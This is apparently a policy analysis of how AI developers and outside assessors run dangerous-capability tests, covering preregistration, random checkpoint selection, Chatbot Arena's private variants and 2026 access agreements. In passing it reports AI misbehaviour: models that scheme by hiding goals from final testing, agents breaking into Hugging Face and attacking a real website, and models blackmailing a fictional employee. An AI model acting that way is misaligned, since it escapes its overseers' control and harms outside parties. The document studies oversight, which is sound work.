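Economists can register a trial without saying how they will analyse it, so their trials can help show how much the plan's detail matters. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, collected 15,992 test results from 314 articles that reported randomized trials and appeared in 15 leading journals between 2018 and 2021. For 83 of these articles, the researchers had registered their trials before the trials ended, and 44 of these registrations included an analysis plan.

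The team looked for signs of p-hacking, trying different analyses until one gives a statistically significant result. If researchers do this often, unusually many results will fall just inside the usual 5% limit for significance. Registration by itself made no detectable difference. Among registered trials, however, the share of results just inside the limit was about 10 percentage points lower for those with an analysis plan than for those without one.

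Brodeur and colleagues also estimated that, in registered trials without a plan, a significant result was about 2.1 times as likely to be published as a non-significant one. The ratio was about 1.4 in registered trials with a plan and about 1.7 in unregistered trials.

The registrations were often too loose to restrain anyone. Some named an outcome as broad as "health outcomes", and about a third of the results in registered articles were for outcomes that the registration did not mention. Only 29 articles came from trials registered before they started.

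The advantage of a detailed plan is less certain than it appears from these numbers. It disappeared at the 10% significance limit, and trials with a plan did not have significantly fewer results just inside the 5% limit than unregistered trials. Careful researchers may be more likely to write plans, in which case making plans compulsory would not produce the same benefit. The team did not include this comparison in its own registered plan and labels it exploratory. It also reports in a footnote that it had expected over 400 articles and about 20,000 results, which is another departure from the plan.

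The word "registered" on a developer's report is weak evidence that registration limited the developer's discretion. A reader needs to see when the developer registered the plan and how precisely the plan defined the score.

### Registering for a language model that does not exist yet

*Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, which kept its pilot on existing models separate from the real test on new ones, also measured how much this protects against p-hacking. Researchers who use language models to label data can adjust the prompt until the labels support the conclusion they want, but they cannot do this with a model that does not exist yet.

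The team used two tasks with known answers. In one, models had to say whether each of 100 peer reviews from 2020 was written by a human or an AI. The reviews predate public chatbots, so a model that labels several as AI-written is wrong. In the other, models read 100 pairs of food diaries from consecutive days and judged on which day the person had eaten fewer calories. The second day was lower in about 50% of pairs, since the people had received no treatment between the two days.

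The 11 configurations varied the prompt, the worked examples, the sampling settings and the number of items the model saw at once. The researchers counted a configuration as a successful hack if the model labelled at least 3% of reviews as AI-written, or chose the second day in at least 53% of pairs. Across all 20 models, most hacks failed on the next model:

| Task | Successful hacks | Failed on the next model | Share |
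|---|---|---|---|
| Peer reviews | 23 | 17 | 74% |
| Food diaries | 44 | 32 | 73% |

When the researchers imitated someone who picks the most promising configuration to register, at least 60% of hacks still failed. The protocol didn't noticeably reduce the chance of detecting a real effect. Waiting for a newer model without registering anything would have given much less protection, because four of the six later models still gave a false result under at least one configuration.

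However, many of these hacks may have been luck. A model that guessed at random on 100 diary pairs would score at least 53% about 30% of the time. In the study's published results, 44 of the 184 valid diary scores (24%) reached that level. After a successful hack, the next model reached it in 12 of 44 cases (27%), so choosing a configuration because it had worked once gave almost no advantage on the next model.

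That supports using registration to stop developers from selecting a lucky score. It is much weaker evidence that registration helps when a configuration biases every model in the same direction. For example, a small token budget would also lower the next model's cyber score, even if the developer had registered that budget in advance. A developer would also normally test its own next model rather than a rival's, and when the researchers looked at one provider at a time, they could say only that at least half the hacks failed, based on small samples.

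The study also shows why a report should give results with and without each deviation. In the registered test, seven configurations had hacked the preceding model, GPT-5.4, and six of them failed on Grok 4.20, the first eligible release. GPT-5.4 had come out shortly before registration and was not on the registered list of pilot models. The researchers declare the addition and state that it does not affect the confirmatory analysis, but it did change the headline figure. If they had started from GPT-5.3 Chat, the model released just before GPT-5.4, there would have been five hacks, and all five would have failed on Grok 4.20. In this case the change was to the researchers' disadvantage, and readers can work this out from the full set of published scores.

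### Applying the evidence to danger tests

Most of this evidence comes from fields where researchers want to find an effect. In medicine, positive results fell after registration. A developer testing for dangerous capability usually hopes not to find it, so if registration restrains developers, more of their tests should instead show high capability.

The difference matters most in human uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. Researchers typically give some participants the model and others only ordinary tools, then compare the groups' success rates. Reviewers can check such a trial as they would a medical one, but they should be more suspicious of a null result. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model and 20% with it. A trial with 50 people per group would miss that doubling about seven times in ten. Detecting it four times in five would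 take about 200 people per group.

A developer could therefore follow its registered plan exactly and still get a reassuring result from a trial that was too small. The plan should state the smallest effect that the trial can reliably detect and explain why a smaller one would be acceptable. It should also specify how analysts will treat participants who drop out or use a model they were not assigned, since the handling of either group can hide an effect.

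### Who could refuse an unregistered assessment

Medical journals can refuse to publish an unregistered trial, and many major ones began to require registration in the early 2000s. But the systematic review *Registration of published randomized trials* pooled eight studies of trials that began enrolling patients after 2005 and found that researchers had registered only about 65% of the trials.

The wording of a registration requirement also matters. In January 2018 the American Economic Association's journals began requiring authors to register field experiments, but Brodeur and colleagues found that only 35% of the test results from randomized trials in those journals came from articles whose authors had registered before the trial ended. An author could apparently satisfy the rule by registering late.

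Funders have more power than journals because they can withhold money before the work starts. All 25 of the later heart trials in Kaplan and Irvin's sample, which the NHLBI funded, were registered in advance. But developers usually pay for their own tests and publish their own model reports, and they can release a model regardless of what a journal editor thinks of the evaluation.

A refusal to accept unregistered results would have to come from someone whose agreement the developer needs. An assessor can refuse to put its name to them without a new law, but it may lose access to the developer's next model. A government department or another large customer could make registration a condition of purchase. A regulator with power over the release itself would have the most leverage. Medical journals endorsed a good standard but largely left the checking to others, so whoever takes the role also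 has to pay people to compare reports with plans.

### Why registration cannot repair a poor test

A developer can register a bad test in full detail and then follow the plan exactly. It might choose tasks that no misuser would attempt, allow one day for elicitation and set a tiny token budget. The score would be low, and the reviewer would find no deviations. Registration could even make matters worse by making the result seem more credible. Brodeur and colleagues suspect that many economists already give registered studies more weight than registration justifies.

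The objection is right about registration on its own. The American Economic Association's registry, for example, does not vet the plans that researchers upload. But an expert who reads the plan before testing can object that one day is too short for elicitation while there is still time to extend it, and the developer cannot dismiss that criticism as a reaction to an unwelcome score.

Some evidence links review at this stage to better work. *Questionable Research Practices, Low Statistical Power, and Other Obstacles to Replicability* describes a study in which 353 researchers compared 29 registered reports with 57 ordinary papers in psychology and neuroscience. They rated the registered reports much higher for rigour, about equal for novelty, and no lower on any of the 19 criteria. More careful researchers may prefer the format, so early review may not explain all of the difference.

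The reply therefore holds only if someone competent reads the plan before testing and has the authority to send it back. If the developer can ignore that person's objections, registration won't make the test better at finding the danger, though it will let later critics point to the one-day budget in a dated document.

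## Letting the assessor choose checkpoints and settings

A developer can still register a plan for a weak test, so another remedy is to let an assessor choose the checkpoints and settings. The assessor then needs a selection method that neither side can manipulate and access to more than the final model.

### How the version affects the result

According to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025), developers usually finish training with several candidate versions that are good at different tasks. In the running example, checkpoint 38 might be best at finding software flaws, but the developer releases checkpoint 40 because customers prefer its answers.

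Safety training can also hide an ability, because it teaches a model to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses a task gets the same score as one that cannot do it. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore lists "helpful-only" versions, which have had no such training, among the things a developer can give an assessor. It also lists the model's chain of thought (its written reasoning), which helps an assessor tell a refusal from a failure.

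Suppose checkpoint 34, the last before safety training, solves 26 of the 100 cyber tasks and checkpoint 40 solves 15. The gap could be due to luck, refusals or a real loss of skill. The assessor can check for luck by testing both checkpoints on new tasks. To check for refusals, it can fine-tune checkpoint 40 on a small set of examples in which a model complies, then see whether the score recovers. If it does, the ability is still in the weights, and someone who steals them or finds a way round the refusals may be able to use it. If it doesn't, checkpoint 34 is a risk mainly while the company keeps or uses it.

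### Apollo Research's case for examining the training run

A model might also hide something on purpose. Apollo Research tests models for scheming, which it defines as covertly pursuing goals the developers did not intend while concealing intentions or abilities. Its *We need 3rd party Training-Run Assessments* (2026) argues that tests of the final checkpoint may miss a scheming model. This would happen only if the model chose its moments well enough never to misbehave visibly under effective oversight, and if its reasoning were too obscure for researchers to predict what it would do in other circumstances. Earlier in training, the same model might have been clumsier or easier to understand.

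A training-run assessment looks for evidence from that earlier period. It can take three forms:

| Form | What the assessor examines | What it could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint evaluation | Answers and reasoning of versions saved during training | A tendency that appears midway and is no longer visible at the end |
| Data inspection | Training examples, practice tasks, reward signals and the model's recorded attempts | Whether training rewarded that tendency |
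| Process review | A record of what the developer noticed and how it responded | Whether repeated fixes removed the warning signs without removing the cause |

In a checkpoint evaluation, the assessor can send the developer a fixed set of tests to run, or it can query the checkpoints itself. Apollo Research prefers direct querying because the assessor can follow up on a strange answer. Process reviews address the risk that a developer that sees alarming reasoning may respond by training the model on more pleasant reasoning. Each such fix can be sensible, but after enough rounds the effect is hard to distinguish from training the model directly to keep its reasoning looking harmless.

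Apollo Research wants outsiders to do this work partly because a developer has little commercial reason to search for a problem that users would never notice. But Apollo is "very uncertain" whether scheming is much easier to detect during training, and it cites no case in which an assessment during training found a scheming model that final testing had missed. It also plans to carry out these assessments itself, so it has an interest in developers adopting them.

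The argument about timing has since grown stronger. In July 2026, during an internal test at OpenAI, the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that testing a final checkpoint could not have caught this, because it happened much earlier in development. The incident supports testing earlier checkpoints for dangerous abilities as well as for scheming.

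### Private variants on Chatbot Arena

The best-documented case of a developer choosing among many versions comes from Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by popularity. Users type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical method in which the difference between two models' scores determines how likely one is to beat the other.

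Singh and colleagues studied records of about 2 million of these contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers. They found that some companies tested several unreleased variants at once under anonymous labels and could choose to publish only the score of the version they preferred. Between January and March 2025, they counted 27 private variants from Meta, 10 from Google and none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images, bringing its total to 43.

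Publishing only the best of several scores inflates the result, because the best score is partly luck. Reporting only the lowest score on a danger test likewise makes the result look more reassuring. To measure the effect of luck, the team submitted two identical copies of a model from Cohere, an AI company. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger Cohere model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

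Arena (also known as LMArena), which runs the site, disputed much of this. It replied that the intervals around the two identical models' scores overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is correct, but a developer exploits noise when it publishes only its best result. The intervals imply a standard error of about 11 points per score, so the best of 27 identical variants would score a little over 20 points too high on average.

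Arena's other objection is stronger. The paper's simulations show large gains, but the figure is about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena pointed out that such figures depend on how much variation the researchers assumed. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks as new votes arrive. It also said any provider could test as many variants as the site had capacity for.

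Both sides have an interest in the outcome. Several of the paper's researchers work at Cohere, which competes on the site. The team never saw the scores of Meta's private variants, so it could not calculate how much Meta gained.

Singh and colleagues recommended that the site permanently publish every score, including those of private variants, and limit each provider to perhaps three variants at a time. The policy LMArena (2025) adopted that September still lets a provider test several variants privately and sends those results only to the provider. If the provider later releases one of these variants, its score counts as preliminary until enough fresh votes arrive. Fresh votes gradually correct a lucky score, but they do not show how many other variants the provider tried.

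### The Llama 4 episode

Meta ran its private tests just before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025. In its announcement, Meta stated that "an experimental chat version" of one of them, Maverick, had scored 1,417 on the site. The version people could download was different.

LMArena then published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. Its answers were long and heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025). LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that this version was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". The released version ranked 32nd when LMArena tested it.

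Meta had put "experimental" in the model's name, and heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* notes that the site's rules did not expressly forbid customized versions. But Meta did not explain that the score belonged to a different model from the one people could download. According to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*, Yann LeCun, then leaving his post as Meta's chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and that the team had used different models for different benchmarks.

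A developer that wanted a low score on a danger test could submit a version that refuses most tasks and release one that refuses fewer. A label like "experimental" would hardly help, because few readers would know how the two versions differed.

### Choosing from a complete list

Neither Apollo Research nor Charnock and colleagues specify how an assessor should pick from a developer's checkpoints. One possible procedure is as follows:

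1. The developer gives a regulator or registry a list of all its checkpoints. Each entry contains the checkpoint's number, the time the developer saved it, the checkpoint from which its training continued, and the hash of its weights.
2. The assessor registers how many checkpoints it will test and how it will choose them.
3. The assessor makes the choice by lot, by risk or by a mixture of the two.
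4. The developer provides the chosen checkpoints within a short deadline, and the assessor checks their hashes against the list.
5. The assessor decides on the prompts, tools, token budget, number of attempts and safeguards, and tests each checkpoint.
6. The assessor tests the highest-scoring checkpoint again on fresh tasks.

The developer must submit its list of checkpoints before the draw, or it could leave off any that the assessor picked. The random numbers should come from a source that neither side controls, such as a public lottery held after the list is submitted. Matching hashes show that the developer supplied the listed file, but proving that users later receive the same model takes further technical work.

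The assessor should choose the settings as well as the version, since a score under some settings may be weak evidence of how the model performs under others. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, made this point in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). If the developer could still set the token budget, it could make all 40 checkpoints look weak, and the assessor's choice among them would achieve little. For the cyber test, the assessor might run every chosen checkpoint with safeguards off, and also run the final one with them on.

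The repeat test protects the developer from a false alarm. Suppose ten checkpoints each have a true success rate of 15%, below the 20% threshold. Each has about an 11% chance of scoring 20% or more by luck. If their scores are independent, the chance that at least one does is about two in three. If the assessor then tests the top scorer on 100 fresh tasks, it again has about an 11% chance of reaching 20%, so the overall chance of a false alarm falls to about 7%.

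The tasks must be fresh because the first 100 may happen to suit that checkpoint. Repeating the same tasks would preserve this advantage.

The checkpoint with the highest score is not always the most capable. If one of ten checkpoints has a true success rate of 24% and the other nine have 20%, the stronger one will score highest only about a third of the time. The assessor should retest the top two or three if their scores are close, and report all the new scores.

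### How many checkpoints to draw

Suppose that m of the N checkpoints on the list are revealing, meaning that a test of any one of them would expose the dangerous ability. The assessor draws n checkpoints at random without replacement. It misses all the revealing ones with probability

C(N − m, n) / C(N, n),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The numerator counts the draws that contain no revealing checkpoint, and the denominator counts all possible draws.

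With 40 checkpoints, four of them revealing, the first draw misses with probability 36/40, the second with 35/39 and so on. Five draws all miss with probability 36/40 × 35/39 × 34/38 × 33/37 × 32/36 = 0.573, so the chance of finding at least one is about 43%. The table gives the chance of detection for other numbers:

| Revealing checkpoints out of 40 | 5 draws | 10 draws | 20 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
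| 1 | 13% | 25% | 50% |
| 2 | 24% | 44% | 76% |
| 4 | 43% | 70% | 95% |
| 8 | 69% | 92% | over 99% |

Testing randomly chosen checkpoints will probably catch something that lasts for much of training but can easily miss something brief. If it shows up in only one checkpoint, the assessor has to test half the list to have a 50% chance of finding it.

These figures also hold only if testing a revealing checkpoint always exposes the problem. A checkpoint with a true success rate of 24% will score below 20% about one time in seven. If all four revealing checkpoints have this success rate, ten draws will detect the problem 63% of the time instead of 70%.

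The assessor can do better if the checkpoints that reveal an ability are likely to be next to each other, as they would be if the ability appeared at one stage and disappeared at a later one. It can pick one of the first four checkpoints at random and then test every fourth one after it. These ten tests always include one of any four consecutive checkpoints. However, a developer that learns the first choice can work out the rest.

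### Drawing by lot or by risk

An assessor often has reason to suspect particular checkpoints. It might want to test the last one before safety training, those just before and after a new stage of training, or one that scored unusually high on the developer's own tests. Choosing these can be much more efficient than picking checkpoints at random. But a developer can guess many of the choices in advance, and the assessor's suspicions depend largely on information from the developer.

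An assessor that picks checkpoints and settings at random doesn't need a theory about where the danger lies. It can also state the chance that it missed something, which it can't do when it picks by judgement.

The assessor can combine the methods by choosing five checkpoints by risk and then drawing five of the remaining 35 by lot. If none of the first five is revealing, the lottery has a 48% chance of finding at least one of the four that are. The combination beats drawing all ten by lot if the five chosen by risk are more likely to include a revealing checkpoint than five random draws, which have a 43% chance. An assessor with good information should be able to exceed 43%, but one that knows only the checkpoint numbers should draw all ten by lot.

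### Checkpoints missing from the list

The calculation fails if the developer leaves checkpoints off the list. If all four revealing ones are missing, the assessor could test all the other 36 and find nothing. If two are missing, ten draws from the remaining 38 have a 46% chance of including a revealing checkpoint, instead of 70%. The assessor would still report 70%, because it would not know that any were missing.

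Records that the developer keeps for other purposes could reveal that a checkpoint is missing from the list. Training software normally saves checkpoints on a schedule, so a missing save stands out. The developer's internal test results may include a score for a version that is not on the list. Records of computing time may show several days of training that no listed checkpoint accounts for.

The log that Apollo Research proposes for process reviews would be especially useful. Developers sometimes respond to a problem by going back to an earlier checkpoint and training again from there, which creates a branch. Under the proposal, they would document each branch, what they had noticed and what they changed. If the log shows a branch starting at checkpoint 22 but the list has no checkpoints from the abandoned path, the assessor can ask for them. They may be among the most revealing checkpoints,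 since the developer left that path because something had gone wrong.

A developer willing to falsify a list could also falsify its logs. This would be harder if the developer had to submit a hash of each checkpoint when saving it, before anyone had tested it. Each new entry could also contain the hash of the previous entry, so that deleting an entry later would break the chain. Even then, a developer could train a model on machines that the assessor does not know about.

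Developers also delete old checkpoints, often just to save storage. The rules should specify how long developers must keep each checkpoint. If a checkpoint that the assessor draws no longer exists, the assessor should report that rather than quietly draw another.

### What each access level lets an assessor change

An assessor can choose only from what the developer provides. Charnock and colleagues describe three levels of access, which they believe correspond to the three standards of "appropriate" access in the EU's Code of Practice.

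| Level | What the assessor can vary or inspect | Time | Standard in the Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Checkpoints, helpful-only versions and filters on or off, plus the chain of thought | At least 20 business days | Best practice |
| AL2 | Also fine-tuning on its own data and the way the model selects each word, plus the probabilities the model assigns to words | At least 20 business days | State of the art |
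| AL3 | Also the training objective used in fine-tuning and the model's internal calculations | More than 20 business days | More innovative |

In principle, AL1 would let the assessor carry out most of the procedure, including testing several checkpoints, switching off the filters and writing its own prompts. The assessor would need AL2 to test whether fine-tuning restores an ability that safety training has hidden. Charnock and colleagues consider AL2 "clearly within reach" for leading developers. They found no case of outside evaluators testing a closed commercial model with the full internal access of AL3.

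However, none of the three levels specifies who picks the checkpoints. AL1 lists "model checkpoints", which a developer could satisfy by supplying three of its own choosing. The embedded assessments that OpenAI agreed to in November 2026 don't specify this either. Apollo Research receives "selected" checkpoints, according to the wording Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. An access agreement for this procedure would have to add that the assessor selects the checkpoints from the complete list.

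Actual access has often been below AL1. Outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week with each model. Charnock and colleagues warn that with three weeks or less, evaluators usually cannot design new tests or repeat failed ones. An assessor with one week and ten checkpoints would have less than a day for each.

### Compute, security and delay

Testing more checkpoints uses more computing power. In the example plan, each checkpoint gets three attempts at each of 100 tasks, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt, or at most 30 billion tokens in total. Ten checkpoints could use 300 billion. The assessor could reduce this by first giving each checkpoint one attempt per task with a limit of 10 million tokens, which would use at most 10 billion across all ten. Testing the best three in full would then use up to another 90 billion. But a checkpoint that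 does well only with a large token budget might be eliminated in the first round.

Security is a more serious concern for developers. Helpful-only versions and early checkpoints can be more dangerous in the wrong hands than the released model, because they refuse less. A competitor could also train a copy of a model on large numbers of its reasoning traces. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, Anthropic and OpenAI worry that evaluators working on their premises could take secrets to rivals. Measures under discussion include having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two companies at once.

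Apollo Research distinguishes between information that is valuable only in bulk, such as reasoning traces, and information that someone could pass on in a sentence, such as an unpublished training method. The developer can protect bulk information by keeping it on its own machines and limiting how much data leaves. For the second type, the usual protection is a confidentiality agreement. Drawing and testing checkpoints mostly exposes bulk information. Checking that the list is complete is more sensitive, because a log of branches may show how the developer trains its models. Apollo Research suggests the developer could redact parts of this log, although each redaction makes it easier to hide a branch.

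Delay matters most when all the testing falls between the end of training and the release. Twenty business days is a long time in a competitive market, and the model may change enough in that time that the results no longer apply. Apollo Research argues that its assessments need not delay a release because they can run alongside training.

A lottery can also work this way. Each time the developer adds a checkpoint to the list, the assessor could select it for testing with a probability of one in four. This gives ten tests on average and a 68% chance of catching at least one of four revealing checkpoints (1 − 0.75⁴), almost as good as drawing ten at the end. The assessor should keep the tasks and any scores below the threshold to itself until training is over, so that the developer cannot train the model to do badly on the tasks, but it should report any score above the threshold at once.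 The final checkpoint would still need a test before release.

### The assessor's own discretion

An assessor that makes these choices also has discretion, and could misuse it by searching for alarming results to get attention or avoiding them to win another contract. The second danger is real because Anthropic and OpenAI choose who reviews them, as Reuters reports.

Tests of scheming show how much freedom a tester can have. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in 2025 the UK's AI Security Institute criticized many of them for relying on anecdotes, lacking hypotheses and control conditions, and exaggerating what the results meant. It also covers an Anthropic study in which models threatened to blackmail a fictional employee. The study's lead author, Aengus Lynch, described adding lines to the prompt to close off other options models tried. He defended this as a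 deliberate demonstration of what could happen, but it does not show how often a model would behave that way with those options left open.

This is less of a problem in tests of ability, because an attack that the model can repeat is real however the assessor found it. But an assessor could still put hints in the prompt, choose unusually easy tasks or report a single lucky score.

The assessor can register its choices too. Besides the usual items, its plan should state the number of draws, the source of the random numbers, the hints it will allow and the rule for retesting. If it chooses a checkpoint by risk, it should write down the reason before it sees any scores, and the developer should be able to add a written objection at that point.

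Registration won't prevent honest mistakes in the assessor's setup. In 2026, Irregular, a company that runs cyber tests for AI developers, traced several incidents to a fault in one of its scenarios. In a related case, an OpenAI model attacked a real website because a supposedly isolated test environment had internet access. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* therefore argues that every test run should leave a record of the version and configuration used. With these records, an assessor that discovers a fault months later can identify the affected scores and, if the developer has kept the checkpoints, repeat those tests.

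## Agreements and laws that decide how much the assessor controls

An assessor can draw ten of the 40 checkpoints by lot only if the developer has agreed to hand over whichever ten are drawn. *Frontier AI Auditing* notes that developers usually grant access through one-off contracts whose terms the public rarely sees. In 2026, several developers and assessors published at least part of their terms.

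An access agreement has to settle eight matters. The table shows what the developer in the running example could do if the agreement left any of them open.

| Term | What the developer could do |
|---|---|
| Scope | Stop the assessor from following up a surprising result outside the agreed question |
| Models covered | Supply three checkpoints of its own choosing |
| Timing | Grant access a week before release |
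| Withdrawal | End the work after an alarming interim score |
| Staff interviews | Decide which employees the assessor meets, and listen in |
| Redaction | Remove the evidence behind an unwelcome finding |
| Publication | Hold the report back until the model is obsolete |
| Payment | Hire a more accommodating assessor next time |

A good term in one row does not make up for a bad one in another. For example, an assessor with the right to publish anything has little to publish if it saw only three checkpoints, all chosen by the developer.

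Time can matter as much as formal access. METR and Redwood Research first planned to spend two days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Reuters, the work grew to six days over three visits, and the researchers received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after they had pointed out gaps. If they had stopped after two days, they would have based their conclusions on the incomplete set. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) recounts that even with six days, they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they rated well below a human researcher's.

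### METR's pilot with four developers

Early in 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR assess the risk of AI agents working inside their companies escaping human control. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) sets out the terms. METR assessed each company as a whole and plans to repeat the assessment periodically, so the timing does not depend on a release date.

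Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model at the time, with the raw chain of thought, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. Because the rule required the most capable model, a company could not offer a weaker public one instead. But the company still had to identify that model, and the rule did not entitle METR to earlier checkpoints.

METR wrote a private report for each company, and the companies decided which non-public information METR could disclose. The companies had no right to approve the public report, but they saw a draft a week before publication, and METR made small changes in response. Under some earlier agreements, METR needed a company's approval to publish.

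The weakest term let a company withdraw without any announcement at any time before it had approved any of its non-public information for the report. The report covers four companies, but readers can't tell from it whether a fifth joined and left. A public entry registered before access began would have revealed such a withdrawal.

METR says that under these terms it mentioned redactions only if it judged them highly relevant to its conclusions, and had a fairly high bar for contesting them. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor especially relevant, and tried not to invite comparisons between companies. It attributes such choices partly to its need for good working relationships with developers, and acknowledges that the pilot was not designed to provide robust accountability. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a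 second exercise, covering August to October 2026.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic had given METR confidential material before. For a 2025 review, METR received an unredacted Anthropic report on sabotage risk and a draft of an internal critique, and interviewed key employees (METR, 2025). For a later review, Anthropic supplied five passages missing from the public version of its February 2026 risk report and answered more than two dozen questions, according to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026).

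Despite this cooperation, METR (2026) found in May that the section on automated research did not adequately support its conclusion, and that a staff survey cited there was weak evidence about the overall risk. But a reviewer of a finished report can only comment on tests that the developer has already designed and run.

In October Anthropic gave METR a much larger role. Reuters reported on 15 October that six METR employees had received Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture.

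The arrangement is the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing:

- In the first, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish.
- In the second, they receive more information and can publish without approval. Anthropic may redact, but they can challenge the redactions in public.
- In the third, they have employee-like access and similar publication rights to those in the second.

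Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices, and can demand only narrowly defined redactions. METR did not immediately comment on this description to Reuters. METR can question a redaction publicly as long as it does not reveal what Anthropic removed.

The ban on seeing the architecture does little harm in a cyber test, because an assessor can run a checkpoint without knowing how its layers fit together. METR's freedom to choose versions depends more on the access Anthropic's own risk teams have. If those teams can run any saved checkpoint, equivalent access should let METR do the same. If they have to ask another department, METR will presumably have to ask too.

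SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. It is in the first tier, so it has the fewest rights, even though its subject is a dangerous capability in the strictest sense. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and freedom to publish after the review.

### OpenAI's four agreements

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI announced agreements on 16 November with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. An embedded assessor works inside the company, on its systems. The four organisations have different tasks and rather different rights.

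METR will look for misaligned behaviour (actions that conflict with what the developer intends) in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model tries tasks and the training strengthens whatever earned a reward. METR sets its own priorities and designs its own experiments within that run, according to the passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes from the announcement. Its access includes "sampling relevant checkpoints", records of the model's attempts in training and tests, and monitoring records. OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that this assessment is narrower than METR's proposal for a broad survey of misalignment. METR and OpenAI have also agreed in principle on a second assessment, which would cover OpenAI's monitoring, but have not agreed on its scope.

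Apollo Research is sending six people to OpenAI for four months to examine whether models try to subvert the company's controls, as it explains in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Apollo can query intermediate checkpoints, but only for agreed claims, models and periods, according to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, which summarizes a TechCrunch article. OpenAI may withhold material if sharing it would be technically infeasible, create a security risk or expose intellectual property, but not merely because the material is unfavourable.

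Under an unusual restriction, Apollo also cannot publish what an employee tells it in an interview unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions, so readers would know that something is missing but not what it is.

Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to judge the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed public account of any of the four agreements. Its staff can use a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more, but OpenAI decides. Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI refused. OpenAI must approve the people Transluce sends and can screen them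 for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest.

However, Transluce may not publish results about internal-only models. In the earlier example, an assessor bound by this term could probably publish the released checkpoint's score of 15, but not the above-threshold score of 26 that checkpoint 34 got before safety training. The board committee that oversees safety at the OpenAI Foundation would receive both scores, because it gets Transluce's unredacted findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to that committee.

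Goodfire studies the internal workings of models. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, although it will also publish some findings. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work for OpenAI. Helping a developer find faults during training may well make models safer, but it doesn't check what the developer tells the public.

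### How much the assessors can choose

The next table compares the terms that most directly affect the choice of version and the report. It leaves out Goodfire, whose work is mainly for OpenAI's own use.

| Arrangement | Models the assessor can examine | Developer's power over the report | Does the assessor choose the version? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's pilot | Most capable internal model of each company | Redact non-public information, or leave without notice | No, a rule decides |
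| Anthropic, first tier | Whatever the narrow investigation covers | Approve it before publication | No |
| Anthropic and METR | Those open to Anthropic's risk teams | Make narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly | Probably, if those teams can |
| OpenAI and METR | "Relevant" checkpoints of one training run | Redact confidential information | Perhaps, within that run |
| OpenAI and Apollo Research | Selected models and checkpoints | Redact confidential evidence, or decline to confirm what staff said | Only among those supplied |
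| OpenAI and Transluce | A handful of models | Redact, and keep out results on internal-only models | Only among those supplied |

METR's agreement with OpenAI comes closest to the lottery described earlier, but its use of the word "sampling" is ambiguous. The word could mean selecting some checkpoints from a larger set, as in statistics, or prompting a model for answers, as in AI research. The second meaning is probably the intended one. In that case, the agreement lets METR prompt the relevant checkpoints but does not specify who decides which ones are relevant.

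OpenAI also chose the training run. "Largest to date" is a fairly safe criterion because OpenAI cannot easily manipulate it to exclude a run it would rather not have tested. But if a dangerous ability appeared only in a smaller run, METR could test every checkpoint of the largest one without finding it.

Most of these agreements concern how a model tends to behave when unobserved. A dangerous capability assessment measures what the model can do, so an assessor would also need the right to set the token budget, the number of attempts and the safeguards. METR's freedom to design elicitation experiments within the run is a useful precedent. OpenAI's earlier post, *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), described outside assessments mainly as a way to confirm or add evidence to claims about safety. An assessor limited to that role would be checking a plan written by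 the developer.

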